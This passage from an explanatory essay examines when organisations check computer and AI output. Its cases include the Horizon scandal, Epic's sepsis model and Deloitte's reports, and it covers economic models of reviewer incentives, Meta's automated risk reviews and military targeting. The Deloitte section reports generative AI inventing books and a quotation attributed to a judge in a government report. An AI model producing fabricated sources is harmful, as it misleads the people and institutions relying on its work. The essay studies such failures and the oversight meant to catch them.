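The law made this worse. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to rely on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed the requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. To challenge this presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu held most of it. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*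 reports that only 50 to 60 of those prosecuted escaped conviction. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, however, so the number of convictions overstates how often a court weighed the software against the person and believed the software.

The subpostmasters exposed the errors by finding one another. Each had heard that no one else had the problem, and only after hundreds told similar stories did a software fault look likelier than widespread theft. A group of 555 claimants sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament exonerated most of the others in 2024, after a television drama made the case famous. By June 2026 the victims had received about £1.6 billion in redress.

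Calling all of this deference would be too generous. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded that Post Office executives knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could make errors, and that they maintained the fiction that it was accurate. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair since 2024, admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters". The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises Williams's first volume, which covers the human impact and compensation. The other five volumes had not appeared by July 2026, so the inquiry has yet to publish its full findings on Fujitsu's role.

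Horizon shows how long an institution can keep trusting a computer system over the word of many people when the supplier has the records and managers would be embarrassed to find a fault. It can't show that people trust AI too much, nor how they respond to claims that AI is superhuman, since they only had to believe that accounting software adds up correctly. AI could make a similar dispute harder to settle, because engineers can trace an accounting error to a line of code but often cannot say why a language model gave a particular answer. But many organisations use the same few AI models, so users can compare notes much sooner than the subpostmasters did.

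### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to US hospitals, and the software includes a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic built and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals used the model. They already trusted Epic with all their records, so they had little reason to doubt this one feature.

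In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation, but the researchers found 0.63.

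Part of the gap arose because the model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics usually suspect an infection, so the model could score well in validation partly by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one. In practice it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and produced many false alerts.

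Epic had not necessarily misreported anything. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. A vendor can honestly report a figure that doesn't measure what the buyer needs to know. A hospital therefore needed to ask Epic how it had decided which patients had sepsis and when, not just whether the figure was correct.

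Every hospital that used the model always had the evidence to test it, because its own records showed which patients developed sepsis. But a hospital that tested the model would pay the full cost and share the benefit with hundreds of others, so each could reasonably wait for another to do it. The Michigan data ended in October 2019, and the results appeared in June 2021, when the model had been in wide use for years.

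Epic released a revised version in 2022. The company changed the definition of sepsis, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. That recommendation fits later research from the University of Michigan. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the tool, which more than half of US hospitals use, did worse in hospitals with more sepsis cases, cancer patients and patients with several illnesses. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the tool will work well at another.

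### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the automated system that penalises job seekers who fail to meet the conditions for welfare payments. Deloitte charged A$440,000 and delivered its 237-page final report on 4 July 2025. The report cited books and articles that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge.

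Officials had looked at the footnotes. Emails later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that one official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems three days before the deadline. Nine were broken links, several of which had only a stray space in the address. Nobody seems to have wondered whether the sources were real. The lapse is understandable, since the department was paying one of the world's largest accounting firms for assurance and had no particular reason to suspect that it would cite a book that didn't exist.

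Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors because he knew the field. The report credited a colleague with a book on a subject outside her specialty, and Rudge told the Associated Press that he had "never heard of the book and it sounded preposterous". Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* reports that he found up to 20 errors and alerted the press. A journalist contacted the department on 22 August. The department's files also contain a later check of the report's footnotes, which required a reason to start but no special expertise. The checker went through the footnotes one by one and wrote "unable to find" or "does not exist" beside many of the sources.

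Deloitte gave two accounts of what had gone wrong. In a letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance (2025), it said staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to shorten the summary of a court case. It said the whole team had been trained to check AI output against sources and had reviewed the output, but had missed some of the errors. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology, the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The first letter implies that the reviewers were poor at detecting errors, while the second implies that at least part of the review did not happen. A firm can fix skipped reviews by enforcing its rules, but reviewers who check the output and still miss invented books need more time, different methods or different skills.

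The department had also tried to control the use of AI. Before using any on the project, Deloitte submitted a proposal that covered the tools and their risks, and the department assessed it and agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. The errors came from using AI for a different task, the citations. In a letter of 8 September released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a deputy secretary wrote that Deloitte had never told the department that AI had caused the errors, and she asked for the final instalment of A$97,587 back. The department's approval process could not cover AI use that its supplier did not disclose.

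Even after the errors came out, the department relied on Deloitte to fix them. On 27 August an official asked for a "personal assurance" that Deloitte would verify the corrected version. Deloitte ran a review under its chief risk officer, and the department published the new version on 3 October. Within two weeks Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported new citation errors, and two academics questioned whether their work was relevant to the claims it was cited for. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, seven months after the original, according to the page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

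Deloitte and the department both maintained that the errors did not affect the findings or recommendations. That could be true of the technical analysis of code and business rules, but it is harder to accept for the legal material. According to Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, Rudge pointed out that the corrected version replaced single invented references with as many as eight real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source.

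### Do buyers test AI now?

These three cases are famous because they went badly. A hospital that tries a model, finds it useless and rejects it will rarely make the news, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often buyers defer.

In a survey of US hospitals, reported by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), 65 percent used predictive models in 2023, and most of those used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61 percent said they had tested them for accuracy on their own data. That suggests many hospitals do not trust vendors blindly, though they were reporting on themselves and the survey did not establish how thorough the tests were. Hospitals with high operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test,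 so the hospitals that take the vendor's word may often be those that cannot afford to test.

Some buyers have run their own trials of generative AI and been unimpressed. The UK's Department for Business and Trade gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to about 1,000 staff in late 2024. Its evaluation, published in August 2025, found time savings on some tasks but no robust evidence that these made staff more productive. Many companies also drop AI projects before they reach regular use. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42 percent of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Firms abandon projects because of cost, privacy and security as well as accuracy, so this is only indirect evidence that they check vendors' claims, though it does show that a sales pitch often isn't enough to keep a project going.

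Narayanan and Kapoor found more caution where mistakes are serious. With colleagues, they compiled about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child welfare. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. They attribute the slow adoption of newer methods largely to safety, because complex models are hard to validate, and to regulation. Epic's model complicates this argument, since it spread to hundreds of hospitals before anyone had published a proper independent test. But it was a fairly simple statistical model, and it came in a product that hospitals had already bought.

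Buyers of expert reports seem to check less than buyers of software. In 2026 the government of Western Australia found that a Deloitte report on merging universities, which cost A$166,000, contained false references and addition errors. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors* gives an example in which costs of A$514 million and A$145 million were added up to A$399 million instead of A$659 million. It is unclear whether AI made the addition errors, but Deloitte or the government could have caught them with a calculator, so inability to check does not explain why the client deferred.

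Western Australia suspended Deloitte from most government work for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. But after apparently invented citations turned up in a Deloitte report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada's federal government kept its own $1.1 million contract with the firm. A spokesperson said that it was too early to judge the work and that the contract set conditions on the use of AI, Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors* reports. This may have been a sensible decision about a separate project, but it is also what one would expect if officials feel safer with a well-known supplier, even one with a recent failure.

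Suppliers may not know how good their own AI-assisted work is. In June 2025 the UK's accounting regulator warned that the Big Four firms, including Deloitte, were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). If so, a client who asked one of these firms for its error rate would get only an assurance, because the firm wouldn't have measured the rate.

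There is much less evidence on whether orders from management to use AI change how carefully staff check it. In April 2025, for example, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Such an order gives employees a reason to use AI more, but no similar reason to report the time they spend finding its mistakes. A company could easily measure both AI use and checking time, but published figures are rare, and the most useful ones come from a software firm that told its engineers to double their output. For most other kinds of office work, people outside the company cannot tell whether such an order has reduced checking, and neither can managers who track only how much their staff use AI.

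## When does it pay a firm to drop human review?

The pessimists' argument about competition assumes that firms gain by dropping review. Firms often do gain when an output is rarely wrong or easy to fix, or when its mistakes would mainly harm other people. They gain much less often when a mistake could cost them millions, or when the work that follows takes months anyway. Economic models suggest that review may also decline because a firm may have to pay more to keep its reviewers reading as an AI's errors become rarer. Most of this evidence is theoretical, because firms seldom publish what review costs them or what it catches.

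### A rule for a single output

The following rule is an illustration and not a description of how firms actually decide. A firm gains from reviewing an output when

*s* × *p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *t*.

Here *p* is the probability that the output contains a serious error, *L* is the loss from such an error, *d* is the detection rate, and *s* is the share of the loss that the firm bears. The reviewer's time costs *c*, and the delay costs *t*.

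Suppose a firm bears the whole loss (*s* = 1), its reviewers find half of the serious errors (*d* = 0.5), each error costs $50,000, and a review costs $200 including the delay. If 2 percent of outputs contain a serious error, a review prevents $500 of losses on average, and the firm should keep it. If a better AI cuts the error rate to 0.2 percent, a review prevents only $50 of losses, and the firm saves money by dropping it. But if the firm then trusts the better AI with work in which an error costs $5 million, a review prevents $5,000 of losses and pays for itself again. So better AI reduces the need for review only if firms don't respond by giving it more dangerous work.

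Firms can also reduce *p* or *L* without a human reviewer. An AI reviewer that removes four out of five errors would lower the error rate from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, and a human review after it would prevent only $100 of losses. Lee's safeguards mostly reduce *L*. In his Understanding AI article, he recommends the *principle of least privilege*, which means giving each worker or agent access only to what the task requires. He thinks this is easier with AI agents than with people, because a firm can use a separate copy of the agent for each task. If a firm can also release a change to 1 percent of users and withdraw it as soon as problems appear, a $50,000 error might cost only $500. Lee's safeguards therefore weaken the financial case for the human reviewers he expects firms to keep, at least for work that a firm can undo.

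The rule leaves out some effects of review. Reviewers may improve a plan that contains no error, or spoil a correct one. A firm may also have a good financial reason to pay for nominal review, in which a professional signs a document without reading it. If 2 percent of outputs contain an error and each error costs the firm $50,000, its expected loss is $1,000 per output. If the signature shifts 30 percent of that loss onto the professional or her insurer, the firm saves $300, which is more than the $200 it pays for the review.

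### How much time does review take?

*Amdahl's law*, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times faster. Suppose drafting takes 80 percent of the time on a task and review takes the other 20 percent. If AI makes drafting 20 times faster, the whole task becomes only about 4.2 times faster, and review now takes up 83 percent of the remaining time. Removing review as well would make the task 25 times faster than it was originally. Before AI, removing review would have made it only 1.25 times faster, so a manager who never thought about cutting review may start to see it as the main obstacle.

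The calculation is very different for a factory that takes 12 months to build. Skipping a one-month review cuts the total time by about 8 percent, from 13 months to 12.

Lee's point that physical processes limit the speed of execution holds for factories and clinical trials, but much less for software, advertising, insurance decisions and financial trades, where a computer can carry out a decision within seconds of approval. Even there, a faster process is valuable only if someone is waiting for the result. A firm that needs a report by Friday gains little from having it on Tuesday, so *t* may be close to zero even when review accounts for most of the time the process takes.

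### The human-AI contracting paradox

So far the detection rate has been fixed, but in practice a firm has to get its reviewers to pay attention. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes harder as AI improves. They call this result the *human-AI contracting paradox*, and the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates it in a more general form.

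In the model, a reviewer receives an AI's output, which is wrong with probability *p*. She can submit it unread or check it, and the more effort she puts into checking, the more likely she is to find an error. The firm cannot see how hard she tries, so it pays her according to whether the final output is correct. She knows the AI's error rate and cares only about her pay and effort.

Suppose careful reading costs her the equivalent of $20 in effort and gives her a 50 percent chance of catching an error if there is one. The firm offers her a bonus, *R*, for each correct output. Reading raises her chance of earning the bonus by only *p* × 0.5, because the output is usually correct anyway. She will read only if

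*R* × *p* × 0.5 ≥ $20.

The bonus must be at least $2,000 when the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, and $20,000 when it is wrong 0.2 percent of the time. The firm would have to pay it on nearly every output, since nearly every output is correct. With an error rate of 2 percent and a loss of $50,000, careful reading would prevent $500 of losses for $20 of effort, but the firm would have to pay at least $2,000 to get careful reading with this kind of bonus.

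According to the Wharton summary, a rational firm might respond by delaying adoption, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The summary also suggests that the paradox helps explain why many AI deployments stall, but it gives no data for this.

Yin and colleagues prove that the required payment rises at least in proportion to 1/*p* when pay depends linearly on accuracy. The payment also grows without limit as errors become rarer under other rules that depend only on accuracy, such as bonuses for a high overall score. But the proven minimum for these more general rules grows much more slowly, in proportion to log(1/*p*) if the reviewer is neutral about risk. When the error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, 1/*p* becomes ten times larger, while log(1/*p*) rises by only about 60 percent. The paradox might therefore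 be fairly mild under a well-designed pay scheme, although the theorem does not show that any scheme can reach this minimum.

Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for catching them. In the example above, the firm could insert a known error in 5 percent of outputs and pay $800 for each one the reviewer corrects. She would then expect to earn 0.05 × 0.5 × $800 = $20 per output from reading carefully, however rare the AI's own errors were. Since she can't tell which outputs contain planted errors, she has to read them all. They developed the scheme mainly for people who label data, and it would be harder to use in a law firm because someone would have to write convincing errors and make sure none reached a court.

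A firm could also pay the reviewer only for genuine corrections, which it can identify by comparing the AI's draft with the final version. In the example, this would cost the firm about $20 per output on average, even when errors are very rare. But with an error rate of 0.2 percent, the reviewer would earn $20,000 for about one output in a thousand and nothing for the rest. Few employees would accept such an irregular income, and those who did would have a strong incentive to insist that doubtful changes were corrections.

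The paradox depends on assumptions that often do not hold at work. Most doctors and engineers earn salaries rather than a bonus for each correct output, and they may care about their patients, their colleagues' respect and keeping their jobs. Managers can also observe some effort, for instance by asking a reviewer to explain a plan. The Wharton summary responds that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. A model of purely selfish reviewers can't establish that claim, but the experiment in which recruiters tried less hard with a better AI gives it some support.

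There is also some evidence that better incentives help. In an experiment described in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), incentives that changed with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they also increased mental load and reduced the number of tasks people completed. In the rule's terms, a firm that pays for a higher *d* may also end up with a higher *c*.

The most practical advice in the Wharton summary is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. Suppose the firm with a 2 percent error rate knows that a tenth of its outputs contain 80 percent of the errors. Reviewing one of those outputs prevents $4,000 of losses, while reviewing one of the others prevents about $111. The firm should review the risky tenth and skip the rest. Its review rate would fall to 10 percent, but its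 reviewers would find an error in about one of every twelve outputs they read, which is often enough to keep most people attentive.

### Workers who decide whether to check

Bastani and Cachon's reviewer always starts with an AI's output. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), workers choose whether to do a task themselves, delegate it to the AI and accept the result, or delegate it and check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task herself.

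In the paper's main numerical example, the worker gets the task right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to her employer. If she delegates without checking, her chance of success falls by 10 percentage points, so she loses 1.4 units on average but saves the effort of doing the task. She therefore prefers unchecked delegation to doing the work whenever the task would take more than 1.4 units of effort. Her employer loses 2.6 units on average and gains only 0.3 for each unit of effort she saves. No task in the example takes more than 5 units of effort, so the employer gains at most 1.5 units and is always worse off with unchecked delegation.

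A more accurate AI can lower a worker's success rate. Take a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors and whose task requires 1.3 units of effort. When the AI is right 65 percent of the time, she does the task herself and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the AI improves to 66 percent, her expected loss from delegating is only 1.26 units, so she hands the task over and her success rate drops to 66 percent. Delegating is the best choice for her because her employer bears most of the loss, so she can make that choice without overestimating the AI or being careless.

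Workers who are good at checking benefit instead. With the same numbers, a worker who delegates succeeds more often than she would unaided if she catches more than about 38 percent of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI widens the gap between good and bad checkers. They also find that small changes in ability can make workers switch abruptly from one way of working to another, but the switch becomes more gradual when they add a cost that rises steeply with the amount of work delegated.

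The paper applies the model to data from a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the expert labels completely in 44.7 percent of cases without AI and 39.5 percent with it, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8 percent. Working with the AI took about a third less time. In the model, these figures imply that the clinician detected only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. But the results with and without AI differ by only two cases, so this example only illustrates how to use the model.

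Huang and colleagues suggest that employers reward checking directly when they can observe it, and in their model this leads more workers to check. In practice, though, employers can more easily observe how long someone spent on a document or how many comments they left than whether they understood it. Rewarding what employers can see could therefore produce more review in name only.

False beliefs about AI add to these problems. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to put into each project and how many projects to take on. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always increases the total value of her work. If she overrates it, she may cut her effort so much that a better AI lowers the total over some range of AI ability. If she underrates it, she still benefits from improvements, but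 more slowly. In this model, a manager who repeats a vendor's claim that its AI is superhuman to make staff work faster could reduce the firm's profit.

### What if qualified reviewers become scarce?

These models assume that a firm can find competent reviewers if it pays enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats people who can check AI as the scarce input in the whole economy. It models the cost of checking a task as

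wage × time until the truth is known ÷ the reviewer's experience.

A programmer may learn within milliseconds that code does not run, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. The paper assumes that somebody remains responsible for the outcome until then, which makes long-term decisions expensive to check. A firm checks a task only if the cost is below its verification budget, which corresponds roughly to the left side of the rule above. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have a private incentive to use AI output without checking it.

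The formula probably overstates the cost of checking some long-term decisions. Bad drainage in a factory might take ten years to cause a flood, but a civil engineer could find the flaw in the drawings in an afternoon. The formula accounts for this only through the engineer's experience.

The paper also argues that firms that give their junior work to AI train fewer future reviewers, because people learn to judge work partly by doing it. Experienced reviewers then become rarer and can demand higher wages. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but makes review more expensive later for itself and its competitors. The paper does not estimate how large this effect would be or how soon it would appear.

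### Do competitors force one another to drop review?

Bengio and colleagues warned that competition could force firms to cut back on review. Whether it does depends largely on how much business a firm loses by being slower than its rivals.

Suppose two firms each bear all the losses from their own errors. For each output, a review prevents $500 of losses and costs $150 in staff time. If only one firm reviews, it also loses $400 of business to its faster rival. Each firm then gains by dropping review, whatever its rival does, because it saves $150 and either wins $400 of business from a slower rival or stops losing $400 to a faster one. The total of $550 exceeds the $500 of extra losses. But once both firms have dropped review, neither has an advantage. Each saves $150 and loses $500, so both would be better off if a regulator required them to review. Bengio and colleagues were worried about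 this situation.

If speed were worth only $100 instead of $400, each firm would keep reviewing even if its rival stopped, because dropping review would gain it $250 and cost it $500. In an intermediate case, being first brings little extra business but being last loses a lot. Each firm will then keep reviewing as long as it expects the other to do so, but one reckless competitor can push the whole industry into dropping review.

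A firm may also drop review when it has no competitors. If it bears only 30 percent of the losses from its errors, a review that costs $200 and prevents $500 of harm saves the firm only $150, so the firm will not pay for it. When managers say that competition forced them to cut review, the real reason may sometimes be that most of the harm falls on customers or strangers.

Reputation gives firms a reason to keep human review, because a scandal can cost a firm more than the damage that caused it. Western Australia, for example, suspended Deloitte from most government work. Some customers also punish firms for relying too much on AI. Qi and Wang recount that the payments company Klarna publicised a chatbot that could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents, then brought people back and stressed empathy and service quality. They also cite a 2026 study in which AI made customer-service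 chats more efficient but substantially lowered customers' ratings.

These examples are weak evidence about review, because they are mostly about whether people or chatbots talk to customers. Customers notice immediately when a chatbot is unhelpful, but they can't see whether anyone checked the model that set their insurance premium. An insurer that drops this check may therefore keep their business for years.

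Lee's examples of firms that keep their bureaucracy despite competition, such as banks and drug companies, come from heavily regulated industries. These examples show that competition doesn't always eliminate review, but they are weaker evidence that firms would stay cautious if the law let them choose.

### Meta's risk reviews

For years, teams of people at Meta assessed whether new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the broadcaster NPR on internal documents about a plan to have AI do most of these assessments, with a target of up to 90 percent. According to heise online's *Internal documents*, Meta began phasing in the new system in April and May 2025 and considered more automation necessary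 to compete with TikTok, OpenAI and others.

Under Meta's new system, product teams fill out a questionnaire and get an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what they must do before launch, according to TipRanks. Meta replied that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues" and was automating only "low-risk decisions". Here the AI replaces the reviewer rather than the author, since Meta's own staff largely build the features it assesses.

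Meta's reply could well be right about most of the reviews. A company that constantly updates its apps must make many changes with almost no potential for harm, and under the rule above it should drop human review for these. But Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments* says that Meta was considering AI reviews even for youth risk and for "integrity", which covers violent content and misinformation. These areas are hard to call low-risk, although individual decisions within them may be. Current and former employees also warned that AI might overlook serious risks that a human team would find.

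The team that fills out the questionnaire wants to launch its product, and it may not recognise or mention a risthat an independent reviewer would have asked about. If a feature harms teenagers, they and their families bear much of the loss, so *s* is probably well below 1 for Meta. The company may therefore save money by automating a review even when a human reviewer would prevent more harm to society than the review costs.

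Meta also came close to claiming superhuman performance. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* quotes the company as saying that language models were starting to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". The article also reports that products in the EU would keep a separate review process. Meta faces many of the same competitors there, so competition evidently did not force it to use a single automated process everywhere. However, the reports describe a plan and do not show how many reviews AI eventually took over or whether it missed more risks than people had.

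### Combat

Combat is the hardest case for Lee's argument. In the comments on his Understanding AI article, the reader who raised the bodyguard example called the factory a misleading choice because the speed of the decision matters so little there. If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds and approval takes 30, the approval comes too late to save the ship.

Armed forces accepted this argument for some weapons long before language models. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can detect and fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Nobody reviews individual trades in high-frequency trading either. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that such trading is thought to have played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed, and that new curbs followed, including circuit breakers. These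 halt trading when prices move too far, which gives people time to think without requiring them to approve every trade.

Lee conceded that militaries will give some decisions to automated systems and that this will have bad consequences. But he distinguished tactical decisions from strategic ones. He found it easy to imagine an army letting a drone decide when to fire at its assigned target, much as a Waymo car makes its own second-to-second driving decisions. He found it harder to imagine an army automating the drone's high-level instructions, and harder still the decision about how many drones to send to part of a battlefield. He expected generals or other people to keep control of where to fight and what kinds of targets to attack.

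This distinction is reasonable, because strategic decisions usually allow more time and depend more on political judgement. But the distinction may not be stable. By Amdahl's law, as drones act faster, the people who instruct them take up a larger share of the total time, so an army could gain an advantage by automating those instructions too. Physical limits slow this process, since ships and troops still take days or weeks to move, but these limits matter less for drones already in the air.

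The most detailed public account of review times in targeting suggests that having many targets to review can also make review nominal. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, and that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence officers told him that during part of the war they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army disputed the account and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham relied on anonymous sources, so the 20-second figure is uncertain. But if it is roughly right, the speed of combat does not explain it, because the army often waited for these people to return home before striking them there. The officers had a long list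 of names to get through, and deciding who belongs on such a list is closer to the decisions Lee expected people to keep than to firing a weapon.

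## Does human review still help once the AI is better than the reviewer?

A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI can make its work worse by overruling it. A firm might then drop human review to improve quality, even if review were free and instant. In experiments, people who review a stronger AI's decisions do worse on average than the AI alone. But a weaker reviewer can still help if she has information the AI lacks, or if she can tell which of its outputs to doubt. Some reviewers can do this, though in the best study most could not.

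### How a less accurate reviewer can help

Suppose an AI gets a share *a* of cases right. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors and spoils a share *e* of its correct answers. Her review raises accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *d* > *a* × *e*.

This condition does not depend on her accuracy when she works alone. She might get only 80 percent of cases right by herself and still improve on an AI that gets 90 percent right, as long as she overrules it only when she has information it lacks.

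A reviewer helps only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, and this gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and she corrects half of its errors, she can spoil up to 5.6 percent of its correct answers before she does net harm. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time and she still corrects half of its errors, she can spoil only 0.5 percent. A better AI can therefore turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one, even if she is as skilled as before.

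This calculation and most experiments weight all errors equally. An engineer who delays fifty sound factory plans to stop one factory from collapsing has probably done her job well, but she would score very poorly in a study that counted right and wrong verdicts. She also does less harm by sending a doubtful plan back for another look than by replacing it with her own.

### AI alone compared with AI and a person

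The standard summary of the older research is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. The combination tended to do best when people were better than the AI at the task. In an experiment on classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent.

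Human-AI combinations did relatively better at creating something, such as a piece of writing, than at making decisions. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and nearly all of the experiments used systems much weaker than today's.

Later medical studies fit the pattern for decisions. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians scored a median of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers wrote the prompts for GPT-4 when it worked alone, so better prompts may explain part of the gap. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a larger study of radiologists by the economist Alex Moehring and his collaborators. The AI outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, yet radiologists with access to it did about as well on average as those without.

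Researchers have shown that AI can beat professionals in law and advertising, but the best-known recent comparisons did not test professionals reviewing AI output. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, describes a legal research test run by the evaluation company Vals AI. Lawyers with digital search tools scored a median of 69 percent, ChatGPT scored 74 percent and the best specialised product scored 78 percent. The test had no group of lawyers checking AI drafts, although junior lawyers at the firm Quinn Emanuel now do this, according to one of its litigators.

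Kahn also describes a study in which business professors at New York University and Emory University tested beauty adverts. Adverts made entirely by AI increased clicks by 19 percent in an online trial. Adverts that human experts made and AI edited did worse than those the experts made without AI. The professors did not test adverts that AI made and experts edited, so we can't tell from the study whether human review would have spoiled the gain. They also found that people were almost a third less likely to buy the product when they knew that AI had made the advert. A brand could therefore have a commercial reason to keep people involved even if they didn't improve its adverts.

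### The order of work and the choice of cases

Whether a person helps may depend on who goes first. In a study of diagnosis that Kahn describes, doctors and ChatGPT together did better than either alone, but only when ChatGPT made the first diagnosis and the doctors gave a second opinion. When the doctors went first, the results were worse than ChatGPT's alone. This is encouraging for human review, which also puts the person second. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it or the doctor went first, so it would be unwise to redesign a clinic around the order alone.

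The radiologists mainly had difficulty combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment. They gave the prediction too little weight and overlooked that it was based on the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks it may be a tumour, and the AI gives a high probability because of the same shadow. She should become only slightly more confident, because she has learned little new. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the radiologist doesn't have, could sometimes lead to better joint decisions.

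A simpler solution is to divide the cases between people and AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023), the full paper on the radiologists, concludes that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also supports dividing the cases, since people did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. A firm that followed this advice would stop reviewing the cases where the AI was confident. That works only if the AI's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy, so the firm would still need to check a random sample of those cases.

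Hospitals can also use AI to decide how much human review each case gets, while still having a person review every case. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI rated as low-risk, and two read the high-risk ones with the AI's marks to help them. Radiologists in this group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. The trial shows that AI can help a hospital make better use of its radiologists, but it doesn't show whether they are needed, because no group was screened by AI alone.

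### Do reviewers know things that the AI doesn't?

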